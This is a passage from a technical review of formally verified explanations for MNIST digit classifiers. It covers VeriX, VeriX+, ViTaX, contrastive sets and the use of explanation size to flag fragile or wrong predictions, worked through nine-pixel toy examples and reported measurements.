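| Large weights first: weight | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
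| Reach if this pixel is free too | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Outcome | free | free | free | fixed | free | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

Visiting the small weights first leaves two pixels fixed, those with weights 5 and 4. Visiting the large weights first leaves five pixels fixed, those with weights 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets are sufficient and minimal, and they have no pixel in common.

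A set is sufficient here if its weights add up to at least 8, and minimal if removing any one pixel brings the sum to 7 or less. Including the two above, 44 sets meet both conditions, and each is a verified explanation of the same label: 3 have two pixels, 21 have three, 16 have four and 4 have five. Every pixel belongs to at least one of these sets, but none belongs to all of them. A pixel is therefore irrelevant only relative to a particular explanation. For example, the pixel with weight 5 is the most influential in the image, but it is irrelevant if the five pixels with smaller weights stay fixed.

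A minimal explanation can therefore have more pixels than a smallest one. An explanation is minimal if removing any of its pixels would lose the guarantee, and smallest if no other explanation has fewer pixels. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls these subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal explanations. There can be more than one smallest explanation, as in the example, where three different pairs of pixels each guarantee the label.

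In this simple case, visiting pixels in order of increasing weight always produces a smallest explanation. For a given number of free pixels, those with the smallest weights can change the score least, so if changing them can flip the label, changing any other set of the same size can too. This argument works for any two-class score that is a sum of one term per pixel. It fails for a network with hidden layers, where the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, and it also fails when changes to different pixels favor different competing classes.

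For such networks, Ignatiev and colleagues describe an exact search. It collects images that receive a different label, each of which changes a certain set of pixels. An explanation must fix at least one pixel from each of these sets. The search repeatedly finds the smallest set of pixels that does so for the images collected so far, then checks whether fixing those pixels guarantees the label. If it does, no smaller explanation exists. Otherwise, the check produces a new image to add to the collection, and the search continues.

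The number of rounds in the exact search can grow exponentially, whereas the one-pass method needs only one check per pixel. On MNIST, the exact search did not finish for any image within an hour. It did finish on several small tabular datasets, where its explanations were modestly smaller. For networks that predict the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, the smallest explanations averaged 3.46 votes and the minimal ones 4.56. For glass samples with nine measurements each, the averages were 7.68 and 7.82 measurements. The gap for digits with 784 pixels is unknown, but the order in which pixels were checked had a large effect in the VeriX measurements, which gives some reason to expect a wider gap.

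The order in which pixels are removed also affects where the fixed pixels lie. Ignatiev and colleagues first removed pixels row by row from the top left corner, and the explanations of a 1 and a 3 ended up in the lower part of the image. They concede that these explanations are correct but give a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose the label. When they started with the pixels furthest from the centre, the explanations moved towards the centre. When they removed dark pixels first, mostly light ones remained.

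Sets of pixels that resemble the digit also call for some caution, because the resemblance depends partly on the order someone chose for freeing pixels. If a procedure tries to free the background first, the remaining pixels will tend to lie on the stroke, and a person will find that convincing. The proof is equally valid for the sets that don't resemble the digit.

### Ordering the pixels by sensitivity

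Since pixels visited early are more likely to end up free, a small explanation is more likely if the least influential pixels come first. Wu and colleagues estimate the influence of a pixel by changing it alone and observing the network's confidence in the predicted class:

sensitivity(i) = confidence(x) − confidence(x with pixel i replaced).

For digits, VeriX replaces a pixel value v with 1 − v, which swaps black and white. Setting the pixel to zero, as it does for traffic signs, would be of little use because most of a digit's background pixels are already zero. VeriX then visits the pixels from the least to the most sensitive.

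Ordering the pixels by sensitivity makes explanations much smaller. At a budget of 0.05, explanations of MNIST digits averaged 180.6 pixels (23% of the image) with this order and 294.2 pixels (38%) with a random one. Wu and colleagues also computed explanations for the first ten test images using 100 random orders each, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation. The reduction was similar with the incomplete verifier, where the averages were 330.8 and 467.4 pixels.

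These numbers come from a deliberately simple network with two hidden layers of ten units each and 92.26% accuracy. They show that the order matters a great deal, but a better network may need a very different number of pixels.

The estimate is also crude. It turns a pixel from black to white, although the budget permits a change of only 0.05, and it changes one pixel at a time, although the risk to the label comes from many changing together. A grey pixel with a value of 0.5 stays at 0.5 when reversed, so its estimated sensitivity is zero no matter how much the network relies on it. Few pixels in a digit have exactly that value, but those at the edge of a stroke can come close. These flaws don't affect the guarantee, because a bad pixel order can only make the explanation larger.

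*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that estimates each pixel's sensitivity with bound propagation instead of a trial change. The method lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the logit of the predicted class. It then orders the pixels from the highest bound to the lowest, which leads to smaller explanations than the original ordering.

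De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead rank the pixels by a lower bound on the lead over the strongest rival. Suppose one pixel can lower the logit of "3" by 0.3 but always lowers the logit of "5" by the same amount, so the lead doesn't change. Another can lower the logit of "3" by only 0.1 while raising that of "5" by 0.2, which cuts the lead by 0.3. A ranking by the logit of "3" would free the second pixel first, even though it is the only one of the two that can reduce the lead, whereas a ranking by the lead would free the first.

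Smaller explanations are more informative because they guarantee the label while leaving more pixels free to vary. Wu and colleagues suggest that size could also roughly indicate how trustworthy an explanation is, because the sensitivity order produces explanations that are both smaller and more sensible-looking. This is a weaker reason to prefer small explanations, since all minimal explanations carry the same guarantee, and how sensible they look depends partly on the order, as experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues show.

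### From the empty set to the whole image

If x is robust at the chosen budget, every check succeeds and all pixels end up free, so the explanation is empty. The last check then proves that x is robust. The nine-pixel image with a margin of 2.5 is an example. Wu and colleagues say that such an input has no valid explanation and that a meaningful one requires a larger budget. We can equally say that the explanation has size zero. With a complete verifier, the explanation is empty exactly when the input is robust. An empty explanation still proves robustness if the verifier is incomplete, but the verifier may leave some pixels fixed in a robust image.

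At the other extreme, the explanation is the whole image when changing any one pixel alone can change the label. In the nine-pixel example at a budget of 0.1, the margin would have to be 0.1 or less, so that even a pixel with weight 1 could reduce it to zero. The set may also include every pixel because the verifier is too weak to prove anything, in which case the explanation provides no information about the image.

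The budget determines where between these extremes an image falls. For the nine-pixel image with a margin of 1.5, the smallest explanation grows as follows:

| Budget | Pixels in the smallest explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 9 |

Wu and colleagues show the same effect on a handwritten "0". They start with a budget of 100%, at which a pixel can take any value, and lower it in steps to 10% and then to 5%, colouring the pixels that become irrelevant at each step. The pixels still in the explanation at 5% roughly trace the "0". At 1%, every pixel is irrelevant and the image is robust. They say the pixels remaining at 5% cannot change by even that much without altering the prediction. This is too strong under their own definition, because changing such a pixel may alter the prediction only if some irrelevant pixels change too.

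An explanation at a smaller budget does not always lie inside the one at a larger budget, although the coloured picture suggests that it does. A set of free pixels that is safe at one budget is also safe at every smaller budget, so the smallest explanation never grows when the budget falls, but individual pixels can still enter an explanation. In the example with large weights first, pixel 5 is free at a budget of 0.1. At 0.09, pixel 4 passes its check and becomes free, which uses up most of the remaining room, so pixel 5 has to stay fixed. Starting each run with the pixels that were already free at the larger budget produces nested explanations.

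The number of explanations also changes with the budget, and it can fall as the budget grows. For the nine-pixel image, the empty set is the only explanation below a budget of about 0.068, there are 44 explanations at 0.1, and from 1.5 upwards there is again only one, the whole image. This contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's statement that the number never decreases as the budget grows.

An explanation's size therefore means little unless the budget is also given. Wu and colleagues consider the budget difficult to choose, because a large one lets hardly any pixel change and a small one makes nearly all of them irrelevant. They leave the choice to the user. Comparisons between digits must use the same budget, network, verifier and method of ordering the pixels, since changing any of these can change the size of the explanation for the same image.

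## Which pixels turn one digit into another

A verified explanation lists pixels that, if their values stay fixed, keep the label from changing. Someone examining a misclassified digit usually wants to know instead which changes produced the wrong label. VeriX collects some of this information as a by-product.

### A counterfactual for every fixed pixel

When VeriX fails to free a pixel, it stores the differently labelled image that the verifier found. Wu and colleagues point out that each explanation pixel therefore comes with its own counterfactual without extra computation, although on large networks the verifier may run out of time before finding one.

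Each counterfactual changes exactly one pixel of the final explanation, along with any number of irrelevant pixels. The counterfactual for a pixel i can differ from the original only at i and at pixels that VeriX had already freed. It must differ at i, because the verifier had proved that changing the freed pixels alone cannot change the label.

The irrelevant pixels can account for most of the change in the score. In the nine-pixel example with a margin of 1.5 and a budget of 0.1, one explanation consists of the pixels with weights 5 and 4. A counterfactual for the pixel with weight 4 can lower the score by up to 1.7, of which that pixel contributes 0.4 and the seven irrelevant pixels contribute 1.3. A picture that highlights only the pixel with weight 4 therefore leaves out about three quarters of the change.

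Wu and colleagues group the pixels of an explanation by the wrong digit that the network assigns to their counterfactuals. For a handwritten "1", some pixels have counterfactuals labelled "8", others "5" and others "2". Many of these pixels lie in the black background. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the absence of white pixels there to rule out the other digits.

The picture is an incomplete list of what rules out an "8". The verifier stops at the first image with a different label, so a pixel marked "8" might also allow a "5", and another verifier could mark the same pixel differently. Fixing only the pixels marked "8" doesn't exclude an "8" either, because the explanation's other pixels could then change.

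Wu and colleagues drew altered versions of a handwritten "2" that might be read as a "0" or a "3", and a third, without the white pixels at the bottom, that might pass for a "7". These drawings are meant to give an intuition, and the verifier did not produce them. At the budget of 0.05 in their MNIST experiments, a real counterfactual still looks like a "2" to a person, although the network labels it as another digit. The drawings offer a plausible reason why the network is sensitive in those places, but the proof doesn't test it.

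### Missing ink as part of an explanation

The idea that absent ink helps to explain a label predates VeriX. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) introduced the contrastive explanations method (CEM), which explains a label through pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the image whose presence is enough for the label, and a pertinent negative is something whose absence is necessary for it. The terms come from medicine and criminology. For example, a doctor may settle on a diagnosis partly because the patient has no sputum or chills. In an MNIST image, a pixel with the value zero counts as absent, so CEM searches the black background for pertinent negatives. For a "3", a pertinent negative could be the missing strokes on the left that would make it an "8".

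VeriX treats white stroke pixels and black background pixels alike. Both can belong to the same verified explanation, and both matter because letting one more of them vary would allow the label to change.

CEM and verified explanations differ more in their guarantees. CEM finds a pertinent negative by numerical optimization, which produces a concrete image with a different label but doesn't prove that a smaller addition would have failed to change the label. CEM also tests a pertinent positive on a single image, with all other ink removed, whereas a verified explanation covers every permitted combination of values for the other pixels.

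CEM penalizes large changes but doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so it may add clearly visible ink. The result is often useful for showing how two digits differ in shape, but not for explaining how a faint perturbation causes a network to mislabel a digit. A pertinent negative also can only add ink, so the search would miss any effect that comes from fading the white strokes. In the earlier illustration with 784 pixels, that fading accounted for about a quarter of the attack's effect on the score.

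### Sets of pixels that can change the label

A verified explanation E of the original image x restricts which adversarial examples x′ are possible within the budget.

If x′ agreed with x on every pixel in E, sufficiency would give label(x′) = label(x).

But label(x′) ≠ label(x), so x′ must change at least one pixel in E.

The argument applies to every verified explanation of x. In the nine-pixel example, an attack must change at least one pixel in each of the 44 explanations.

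Huang and Marques-Silva describe the attacker's side with a matching definition. A set C of pixels is a contrastive set for x if it meets two conditions:

- Some image with a different label equals x on all pixels outside C and differs from x by at most ε on each pixel in C.
- No smaller set inside C has this property.

The pixels that an adversarial example changes always contain a contrastive set, but there may be many more of them than the attack needed.

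Contrastive sets and verified explanations determine each other. Suppose that we fix the pixels in a set A. The label is guaranteed exactly when the remaining pixels can't change it, which means that they contain no contrastive set. In other words, A must include at least one pixel from every contrastive set. Mathematicians call a set that meets every set in a collection a hitting set, and a minimal one if no pixel can be left out. So:

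- the verified explanations are the minimal hitting sets of all the contrastive sets;
- the contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of all the verified explanations.

When changes are not limited, this relationship follows from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faults in a system. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that it still holds when changes are limited. The exact search for a smallest explanation described earlier also depends on it.

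Their classifier with three numbers, for example, labels the input (1, 1, 1) as 1. That label requires x₁ to lie strictly between 0 and 2. If the changes may add up to at most 1, setting x₁ to 0 or 2 changes the answer, but no permitted change to x₂ and x₃ does. The only contrastive set is therefore {x₁}, and so is the only explanation. Without a limit, changing any one of the three numbers can change the answer, so there are three contrastive sets with one member each. A hitting set has to include all three numbers, which is why the explanation without a limit was the whole input.

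*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example in which the two collections differ. Its toy network has three inputs that can each be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the third value alone guarantees the label, and so do the first two together. A contrastive set must therefore include the third input and one of the other two. Bassan and Katz show that changing the second and third inputs alters the label. By the same reasoning, changing the first and third must also be able to alter it.

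They use contrastive sets to estimate how small an explanation can be. Every explanation must contain each pixel that can change the label alone, and at least one pixel from each pair that can change it only together. The smallest explanation therefore has at least as many pixels as the number of such single pixels plus the smallest number needed to include one from every pair. Pairs can overlap, so this second number may be lower than the number of pairs. In the toy network, both pairs contain the third input, so the lower limit is one, which is also the size of the smallest explanation. The estimate works best when pixels may take any value, as in their definitions, because turning a single pixel from black to white can be enough to change the label. At a small budget there may be no such pixels or pairs. The nine-pixel example has none at a budget of 0.1, so the estimate would be zero,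 although the smallest explanation has two pixels.

### Reducing an attack to the pixels it needs

The theorem guarantees that an attack and an explanation overlap, so an overlap found in practice is weak evidence that the explanation contains the cause. PGD changes every pixel whose value affects the loss, unless the change would take the pixel outside its allowed range. In the earlier black-and-white illustration, 417 of the 784 pixels could move in a damaging direction. A typical VeriX explanation in Wu and colleagues' experiments had about 181 pixels. An attack on 417 pixels and an unrelated explanation of 181 pixels would share about 96 pixels by chance.

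A more informative approach is to undo as much of the attack as possible while the label stays wrong. In the nine-pixel example, the full attack lowers the score by 2.2, and the wrong label needs a drop of at least 1.5. The pixels with the smallest weights come first:

| Pixel's weight | Drop that remains if its change is undone too | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 | undone |
| 1 | 2.0 | undone |
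| 1 | 1.9 | undone |
| 2 | 1.7 | undone |
| 2 | 1.5 | undone |
| 3 | 1.2 | change stays |
| 3 | 1.2 | change stays |
| 4 | 1.1 | change stays |
| 5 | 1.0 | change stays |

The remaining pixels, with weights 5, 4, 3 and 3, form a contrastive set. This set overlaps with both explanations found earlier. It contains both pixels of the explanation with weights 5 and 4, and the pixel of weight 3 from the explanation with weights 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The two explanations have no pixel in common, so a set needs at least two pixels to overlap with both.

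As with explanations, the result depends on the order in which we try the pixels. If we start with the largest weights, we can undo the changes to the pixel with weight 5 and one with weight 2, which leaves seven pixels. There are 34 contrastive sets: 1 with four pixels, 15 with five, 14 with six and 4 with seven. All are equally valid answers to which pixels can turn this input into the other class, so someone who reports only one should say how they chose it.

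There are two ways to carry out the reduction on a real network. The faster way takes a particular adversarial example, restores one pixel at a time to its original value, and runs the network to check whether the label is still wrong. This needs only one run per pixel and no verifier. When no other pixel can be restored on its own, the remaining changes still cause a wrong label, so they include at least one pixel from every verified explanation. But they may include more pixels than necessary. Different values for the same pixels might have allowed more changes to be undone, and restoring two pixels together sometimes keeps the label wrong even though restoring either alone corrects it.

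Huang and Marques-Silva's procedure avoids both problems. It starts with all pixels free and fixes them one by one at their original values. After each pixel is fixed, a verifier checks whether any permitted change to the pixels that are still free can alter the label. If so, the pixel stays fixed. If not, it becomes free again and belongs to the contrastive set. With a complete verifier, the final set is minimal. If a check is inconclusive, the safe choice is to leave the pixel in the set, which may then be larger than necessary but can still change the label. Huang and Marques-Silva did not test this procedure on digits. Their experiments computed explanations, not contrastive sets, for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs.

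The budget affects the two kinds of sets in opposite ways. For the nine-pixel input with a margin of 1.5, the smallest sets have these sizes:

| Budget | Smallest contrastive set | Smallest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 9 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 0.08 | 6 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 0.1 | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 0.2 | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 0.3 | 1 pixel | 6 pixels |

At 0.07, the input is barely non-robust. The attack needs all nine pixels, so fixing any one of them, even one with weight 1, restores the guarantee. Attributing the misclassification to a particular pixel would make little sense here. At 0.3, the pixel with weight 5 can change the label by itself, so every explanation has to contain it.

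### Explaining the original or the altered image

VeriX explains the network's label whether that label is right or wrong, so we can also run it on an adversarial example. It then returns a set of pixels that keep the wrong label in place. These may differ from the pixels that the attack changed.

Suppose an attack on the nine-pixel input changes only the pixels with weights 5, 4, 3 and 3. This lowers the score to exactly zero, which is just low enough to change the label. A small change in the right direction to any one of the nine pixels would now restore the original label, so the explanation of the wrong label is the whole image, including the five pixels that the attack didn't change.

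The full attack changes all nine pixels and lowers the score to −0.7. If we fix the pixels with weights 5, 4, 3 and 3 at their altered values, the other five can raise the score by at most 0.7, to zero, where the wrong label still holds. These four pixels are therefore an explanation of the wrong label. This explanation contains fewer pixels than the attack changed, whereas the first attack's explanation contains more, because the full attack moves the score further past the boundary.

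An explanation of the altered image still carries some information about the attack. Let E′ be a verified explanation of the wrong label at x′, computed with the same budget. A mixed image with the values of x′ on E′ and the values of x elsewhere agrees with x′ on E′ and lies within the budget of x′, so it has the wrong label too. It differs from x only at pixels in E′ that the attack changed, so changing those pixels is enough to alter the label of the original image, and they contain a contrastive set. The argument holds for any network, but the contrastive set may be much smaller than E′.

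The simplest way to explain what the attack changed is to start from the original image. Explanations of that image show which pixels every attack had to change, and a reduced attack shows which of the changes were enough to change the label. An explanation of the altered image is more useful for other purposes, such as finding how much of the image must stay unchanged for the error to persist.

### Explanations aimed at one wrong digit

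All the sets so far treat every wrong label alike, but some errors are worse than others. In the standard example from *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a car that misreads a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit is far more dangerous than one that misreads it as a no-passing sign. With the paper's tool, ViTaX, the user therefore chooses a wrong label as the target, and the tool examines only the boundary between the current label and that target.

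Let y be the current label, t the target and A a set of pixels. Only the pixels in A may change, each by at most ε. A verifier computes bounds on the two logits over all such images, and the targeted property holds if

lowest possible logit of y > highest possible logit of t.

If it holds, no permitted change to the pixels in A can raise t's score to y's. Wang and colleagues call this a semifactual guarantee, because it has the form "even if these pixels change, the network will not switch to t".

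The test is sound but stricter than it needs to be. It compares the range of each logit separately, so failing it doesn't prove that the label can change. Suppose that, in the earlier image with a logit of 8.1 for "3" and 6.4 for "5", changing a set of pixels can move both logits up or down together by up to 1. The range for "3" is then 7.1 to 9.1, and the range for "5" is 5.4 to 7.4. The ranges overlap, so the test fails, even though "3" leads by 1.7 in all of these images.

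ViTaX chooses the set A in two steps. It first ranks all pixels by how steeply the target's logit changes with each of them, with the steepest first. It then looks for the longest initial stretch of this ranking that passes the test. Adding pixels can only widen the exact ranges of the logits, so a binary search works. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with 16 pixels:

1. All 16 pixels fail the test.
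2. The first 8 fail.
3. The first 4 pass.
4. The first 6 fail.
5. The first 5 pass, so A consists of these five.

The search needs about 10 checks for a digit's 784 pixels, while VeriX needs 784. But the result depends entirely on the ranking, which uses only the target's logit. If changing a pixel sharply lowers the logit of "3" without affecting that of "5", the pixel would rank near the bottom for the target "5", even though changing it helps "5" overtake "3".

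If the test in the nine-pixel example used the lead instead of two separate ranges, the pixels with weights 5, 4 and 3 would pass, because together they lower the score by only 1.2. Adding the next pixel, which also has weight 3, would bring the drop to 1.5, and the test would fail. ViTaX would then return the first three pixels. The four pixels together are the smallest contrastive set from before, so on this input the search would stop one pixel short of a set that changes the label.

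A large set A therefore means that many sensitive pixels can change together without producing the target, and an empty set means that even the most sensitive pixel fails the test. This is the reverse of VeriX, where a robust input has an empty explanation. Wang and colleagues describe A as a minimal set of critical pixels and count a smaller A as better. But the search looks for the largest set that passes, so with the same ranking and budget, a smaller A is a weaker guarantee. In their experiments, a faster verifier with looser bounds returned 111 pixels on average, while an exact one returned 130. They suggest that the looser bounds may lead to a more critical set, but a simpler explanation is that the faster verifier could prove less with looser bounds.

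Wang and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled MNIST test images, about ten of each digit, and computed A with each wrong digit as the target. The table gives the average size of A as a share of all pixels, for the targets with the smallest and largest sets.

| Original digit | Target with the smallest set | Target with the largest set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 (5.8%) | 0 (11.0%) |
| 3 | 5 (13.3%) | 4 (20.9%) |
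| 4 | 9 (9.6%) | 1 (17.7%) |
| 5 | 3 (6.3%) | 4 (13.8%) |
| 7 | 9 (11.5%) | 6 (24.4%) |
| 9 | 4 and 7 (10.0% each) | 6 (18.6%) |

For a "4", the guarantee against "9" fails once about 75 of the most sensitive pixels may change, and the guarantee against "1" fails at about 139. The targets with the smallest pixel sets are mostly digits that people would also confuse with the original. This fits the idea that the network's boundaries partly follow the shapes of the digits, although the sample is only ten images per digit. The positions of the pixels also fit this idea, since for one "4" with the target "9", they lie where a stroke would close the upper loop, much like the missing ink in a pertinent negative.

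Wang and colleagues also compare ViTaX with other methods on a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. In the table, fidelity measures how far the target's logit rises when the selected pixels change in the most damaging way, with a deduction if other wrong digits rise above the target. To measure stability, they kept the selected pixels, replaced all the others with pixels from images of the target digit, and counted how often the network did not switch to the target.

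| Method | Pixels selected | Fidelity | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViTaX | 121 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| VeriX | 472 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Targeted search without proofs | 514 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| LIME, adapted to this task | 44 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

(LIME is a heatmap method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image.)

The comparison with VeriX is less favourable to ViTaX than it appears. ViTaX selects pixels for their effect on the target's logit, which is almost what fidelity measures. VeriX selects pixels that should stay fixed, so we have no reason to expect that changing them will have a large effect on one particular target. The sizes of the two sets aren't comparable either, because ViTaX's 121 pixels are free to change, whereas VeriX's 472 must stay fixed, leaving 312 that may change. The stability scores hardly differ between the methods, and they test something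 that ViTaX doesn't prove. The stability test changes every pixel outside the selected set, while ViTaX's guarantee covers changes inside it.

VeriX keeps the explanation's pixels fixed and proves that no change to the other pixels within a budget can make the classifier choose another digit. ViTaX proves that changing only the selected pixels within a budget can't make the classifier choose one particular target digit. Wang and colleagues sometimes state ViTaX's guarantee as one that the original label persists, which is too strong, because a third digit might score higher than both the original and the target. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to other labels when several scores are close, as for a "7" with the target "9", where the score ranges for "8" and "9" overlap.

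VeriX could also target a single wrong digit. At each step, the verifier would only have to check that "9" cannot score higher than "4", and could ignore the other eight digits. The resulting set would show which pixels have to stay fixed to prevent the label "9". An ordinary verified explanation of the "4" always contains such a set, because it rules out all nine wrong digits.

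## Explanation size as a sign of a non-robust or wrong prediction

The easier a label is to change, the more pixels must be fixed to guarantee it. The number of pixels in a verified explanation could therefore indicate how fragile a prediction is, and perhaps whether it is wrong.

The nine-pixel example shows this pattern if the weights stay as they are and only the margin varies:

| Margin | Smallest budget that changes the label | Pixels in the smallest explanation at a budget of 0.1 |
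| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.114 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.068 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.055 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.036 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.018 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 9 |

The pixels outside the explanation must have a combined reach below the margin, so a smaller margin leaves room for fewer of them.

A single verifier run with all pixels free is enough to separate robust inputs from non-robust ones. Explanation size also grades the non-robust inputs, but it doesn't grade the robust ones, because at a budget of 0.1, an image that withstands 0.11 and an image that withstands 0.4 both have explanations of size zero.

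The budget also has to suit the images. At a budget of 0.05, the inputs with margins of 2.5 and 1.5 both have empty explanations, and at 0.4 their smallest explanations have five and six pixels. A budget between these values separates the two inputs much better.

### Where size and distance disagree

In the table above, explanation size is only a coarser version of the margin, because all the inputs share the same weights. In a network with ReLUs, the effective weights differ from image to image. Suppose another input also has a margin of 1.5 but weights half as large. Its reach at a budget of 0.1 is 1.1, which is less than the margin, so it is robust and its explanation is empty. Explanation size therefore distinguishes this input from the non-robust one with the same margin.

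Size also depends on how evenly the weights are spread. In each of these three inputs the absolute weights add up to 22, and the budget for the explanation is again 0.1:

| Absolute weights | Margin | Smallest budget that changes the label | Smallest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 14, eight of 1 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 1 pixel |
| 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.068 | 2 pixels |
| Nine of about 2.44 | 1.5 | 0.068 | 3 pixels |

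The input with one dominant pixel is the easiest to attack, yet it has the smallest explanation, because fixing that pixel removes most of the risk that the label will change. Explanation size is the number of pixels that must stay fixed at a given budget, while the smallest budget that changes the label measures how far the pixels must move. The two are usually correlated but need not be.

The order in which the procedure visits the pixels adds some noise to the explanation size. The input with a margin of 1.5 and the original weights has explanations of two to five pixels, depending on the order. With an unlucky order, it can seem more fragile than an input with a margin of 0.8, whose smallest explanation has four pixels. Averaging over many images reduces this problem, but it remains when someone judges a single image.

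### Measurements on ordinary networks

The earliest measurements come from Li's *Verified Explanations of Misclassified and Adversarial Inputs*, a poster at the 2023 annual meeting of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Li ran VeriX with a budget of 0.05 on an ordinary MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units each. The network classified 93.95% of the original test digits correctly, but only 25.82% of digits perturbed with PGD. Li computed the perturbations on a different network and relied on them transferring to this one.

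Li first compared 100 test digits before and after the perturbation. In 93 cases the explanation was larger afterwards, by an average of 383.33 pixels, which is almost half the image. Only 2 of the 100 original digits were robust.

Li then grouped predictions by whether they were correct. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, the paper on VeriX+, repeats this comparison with 300 images per group instead of 100 and leaves robust images out of its averages.

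| Images | Average size, Li | Average size, VeriX+ | Share robust, VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, correct label | 177.97 | 177.20 | 4% |
| Original, wrong label | 399.84 | 398.85 | 0.3% |
| Perturbed, correct label | 524.9 | 466.30 | 0% |
| Perturbed, wrong label | 556.72 | 562.07 | 0% |

Explaining an original digit that the network misclassifies takes more than twice as many fixed pixels as explaining one it classifies correctly. This is likely because a weak network makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous digits, for which the true and predicted classes have similar scores. With such a small margin, more pixels must be fixed to keep the prediction from changing.

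Explanations for perturbed digits that the network still classifies correctly average 466 pixels, compared with 399 for misclassified originals. Error can't account for the larger size, because these perturbed digits are labelled correctly. A better account is that the attack moved them closer to the decision boundary without pushing them across it. Explanation size also differs much less between correct and wrong predictions among perturbed images than among originals. Size therefore seems to depend on closeness to the boundary, and to be related to correctness only to the extent that wrong predictions lie closer to it.

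Leaving out robust images hardly affects the averages for this network. If the 4% of correctly classified original images that are robust were counted as zero, the average would fall from 177 to about 170. Leaving them out matters more after adversarial training, which makes many more images robust.

The two sets of numbers agree closely, but this is weaker support than it seems because Li also co-wrote the VeriX+ paper. Both studies used the same network design, the same budget and perturbations from another network. The ordinary network's accuracy differs slightly between them (93.95% and 93.76%), so the team probably trained it twice. If so, the second set is a useful check on chance differences between training runs, but not an independent replication. The version published in March 2026 has the same numbers as the 2024 version. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have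 repeated the comparison.

The networks are also tiny by current standards. Explanation sizes differ between networks, even on the same digits. At a budget of 0.05, VeriX+ explanations averaged about 180 pixels for the fully connected network and about 101 for a convolutional network with 96.29% accuracy, so a size threshold that separates right from wrong predictions on one could be useless on the other. For the best certified networks, nearly every test digit is robust at a budget of 0.1, so nearly every explanation would be empty and size could distinguish almost none of the predictions. A larger budget would restore the differences in size but make verification harder.

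Checks that run out of time also enlarge explanations, so an image that is hard to verify can be mistaken for a non-robust one. This probably mattered little with ten units per layer. Anyone using explanation size as a signal on a large network should count the pixels whose checks timed out separately.

### Equal logits do not mean equal margins

To check whether perturbed images have larger explanations simply because the network is less confident about them, Li plotted explanation size against the logit of the predicted class, used as a measure of confidence. For original digits, the two are correlated, and both help to predict whether the label is correct. Original and perturbed digits have similar ranges of logits, but Li found that the perturbed ones tend to have larger explanations even where the logits are similar.

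The logit of the predicted class is a poor measure of confidence. Suppose that one image has a logit of 8.1 for "3" and 6.4 for "5", and another has 8.1 for "3" and 8.0 for "5". The predicted class has the same logit in both, but its margin over "5" is 1.7 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A tiny change to the second image could make the classifier label it "5".

An attack is likely to create this difference because it raises the score of a wrong digit relative to the original one, and the two scores are nearly equal soon after the label changes. A perturbed digit can then have a high logit and a very small margin. In Li's comparison, the perturbed images probably had smaller margins than originals with the same logits, which alone would make their explanations larger.

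The maximum softmax probability is better in this respect. Softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted class k receives

p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₖ)), summed over the other nine classes i.

The differences zᵢ − zₖ measure how far the other digits' logits fall below the predicted digit's logit, and the smallest gap is the margin m. The sum therefore lies between exp(−m) and 9 · exp(−m), so the margin bounds the probability p from above and below. At a margin of 1.7, p lies between about 0.38 and 0.85. At a margin of 0.1, it can't exceed 0.53. Adding 5 to all ten logits changes neither the margin nor p, but it would move the image to a different place in Li's plot.

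A fairer test would pair original and perturbed images with the same margin and compare the sizes of their explanations. If the perturbed images still had larger explanations, the attack would have changed more than the margin, perhaps by moving the image to a place where the scores change more steeply with the pixels. If the difference disappeared, explanation size would only be reflecting the margin, which takes much less computation to measure directly. Neither Li nor the VeriX+ team reports such a test.

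### Detecting misread digits

Average explanation size can differ clearly between two groups of images even when the groups overlap too much for size to be useful on a single image. Detection tests measure this overlap, often with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector that flags every image whose explanation is larger than some threshold catches a share of the misread digits and wrongly flags a share of the others. The curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged for every possible threshold.

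The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen misread digit has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen correctly read one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three misread digits have explanations of 400, 350 and 150 pixels, and four correctly read ones have explanations of 100, 160, 200 and 380 pixels. The misread digit has the larger explanation in 8 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

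The usual baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that correctly classified images tend to have a higher maximum softmax probability than misclassified ones, so a low value can serve as a warning. The network already computes this probability when it produces the label, so no additional run is needed.

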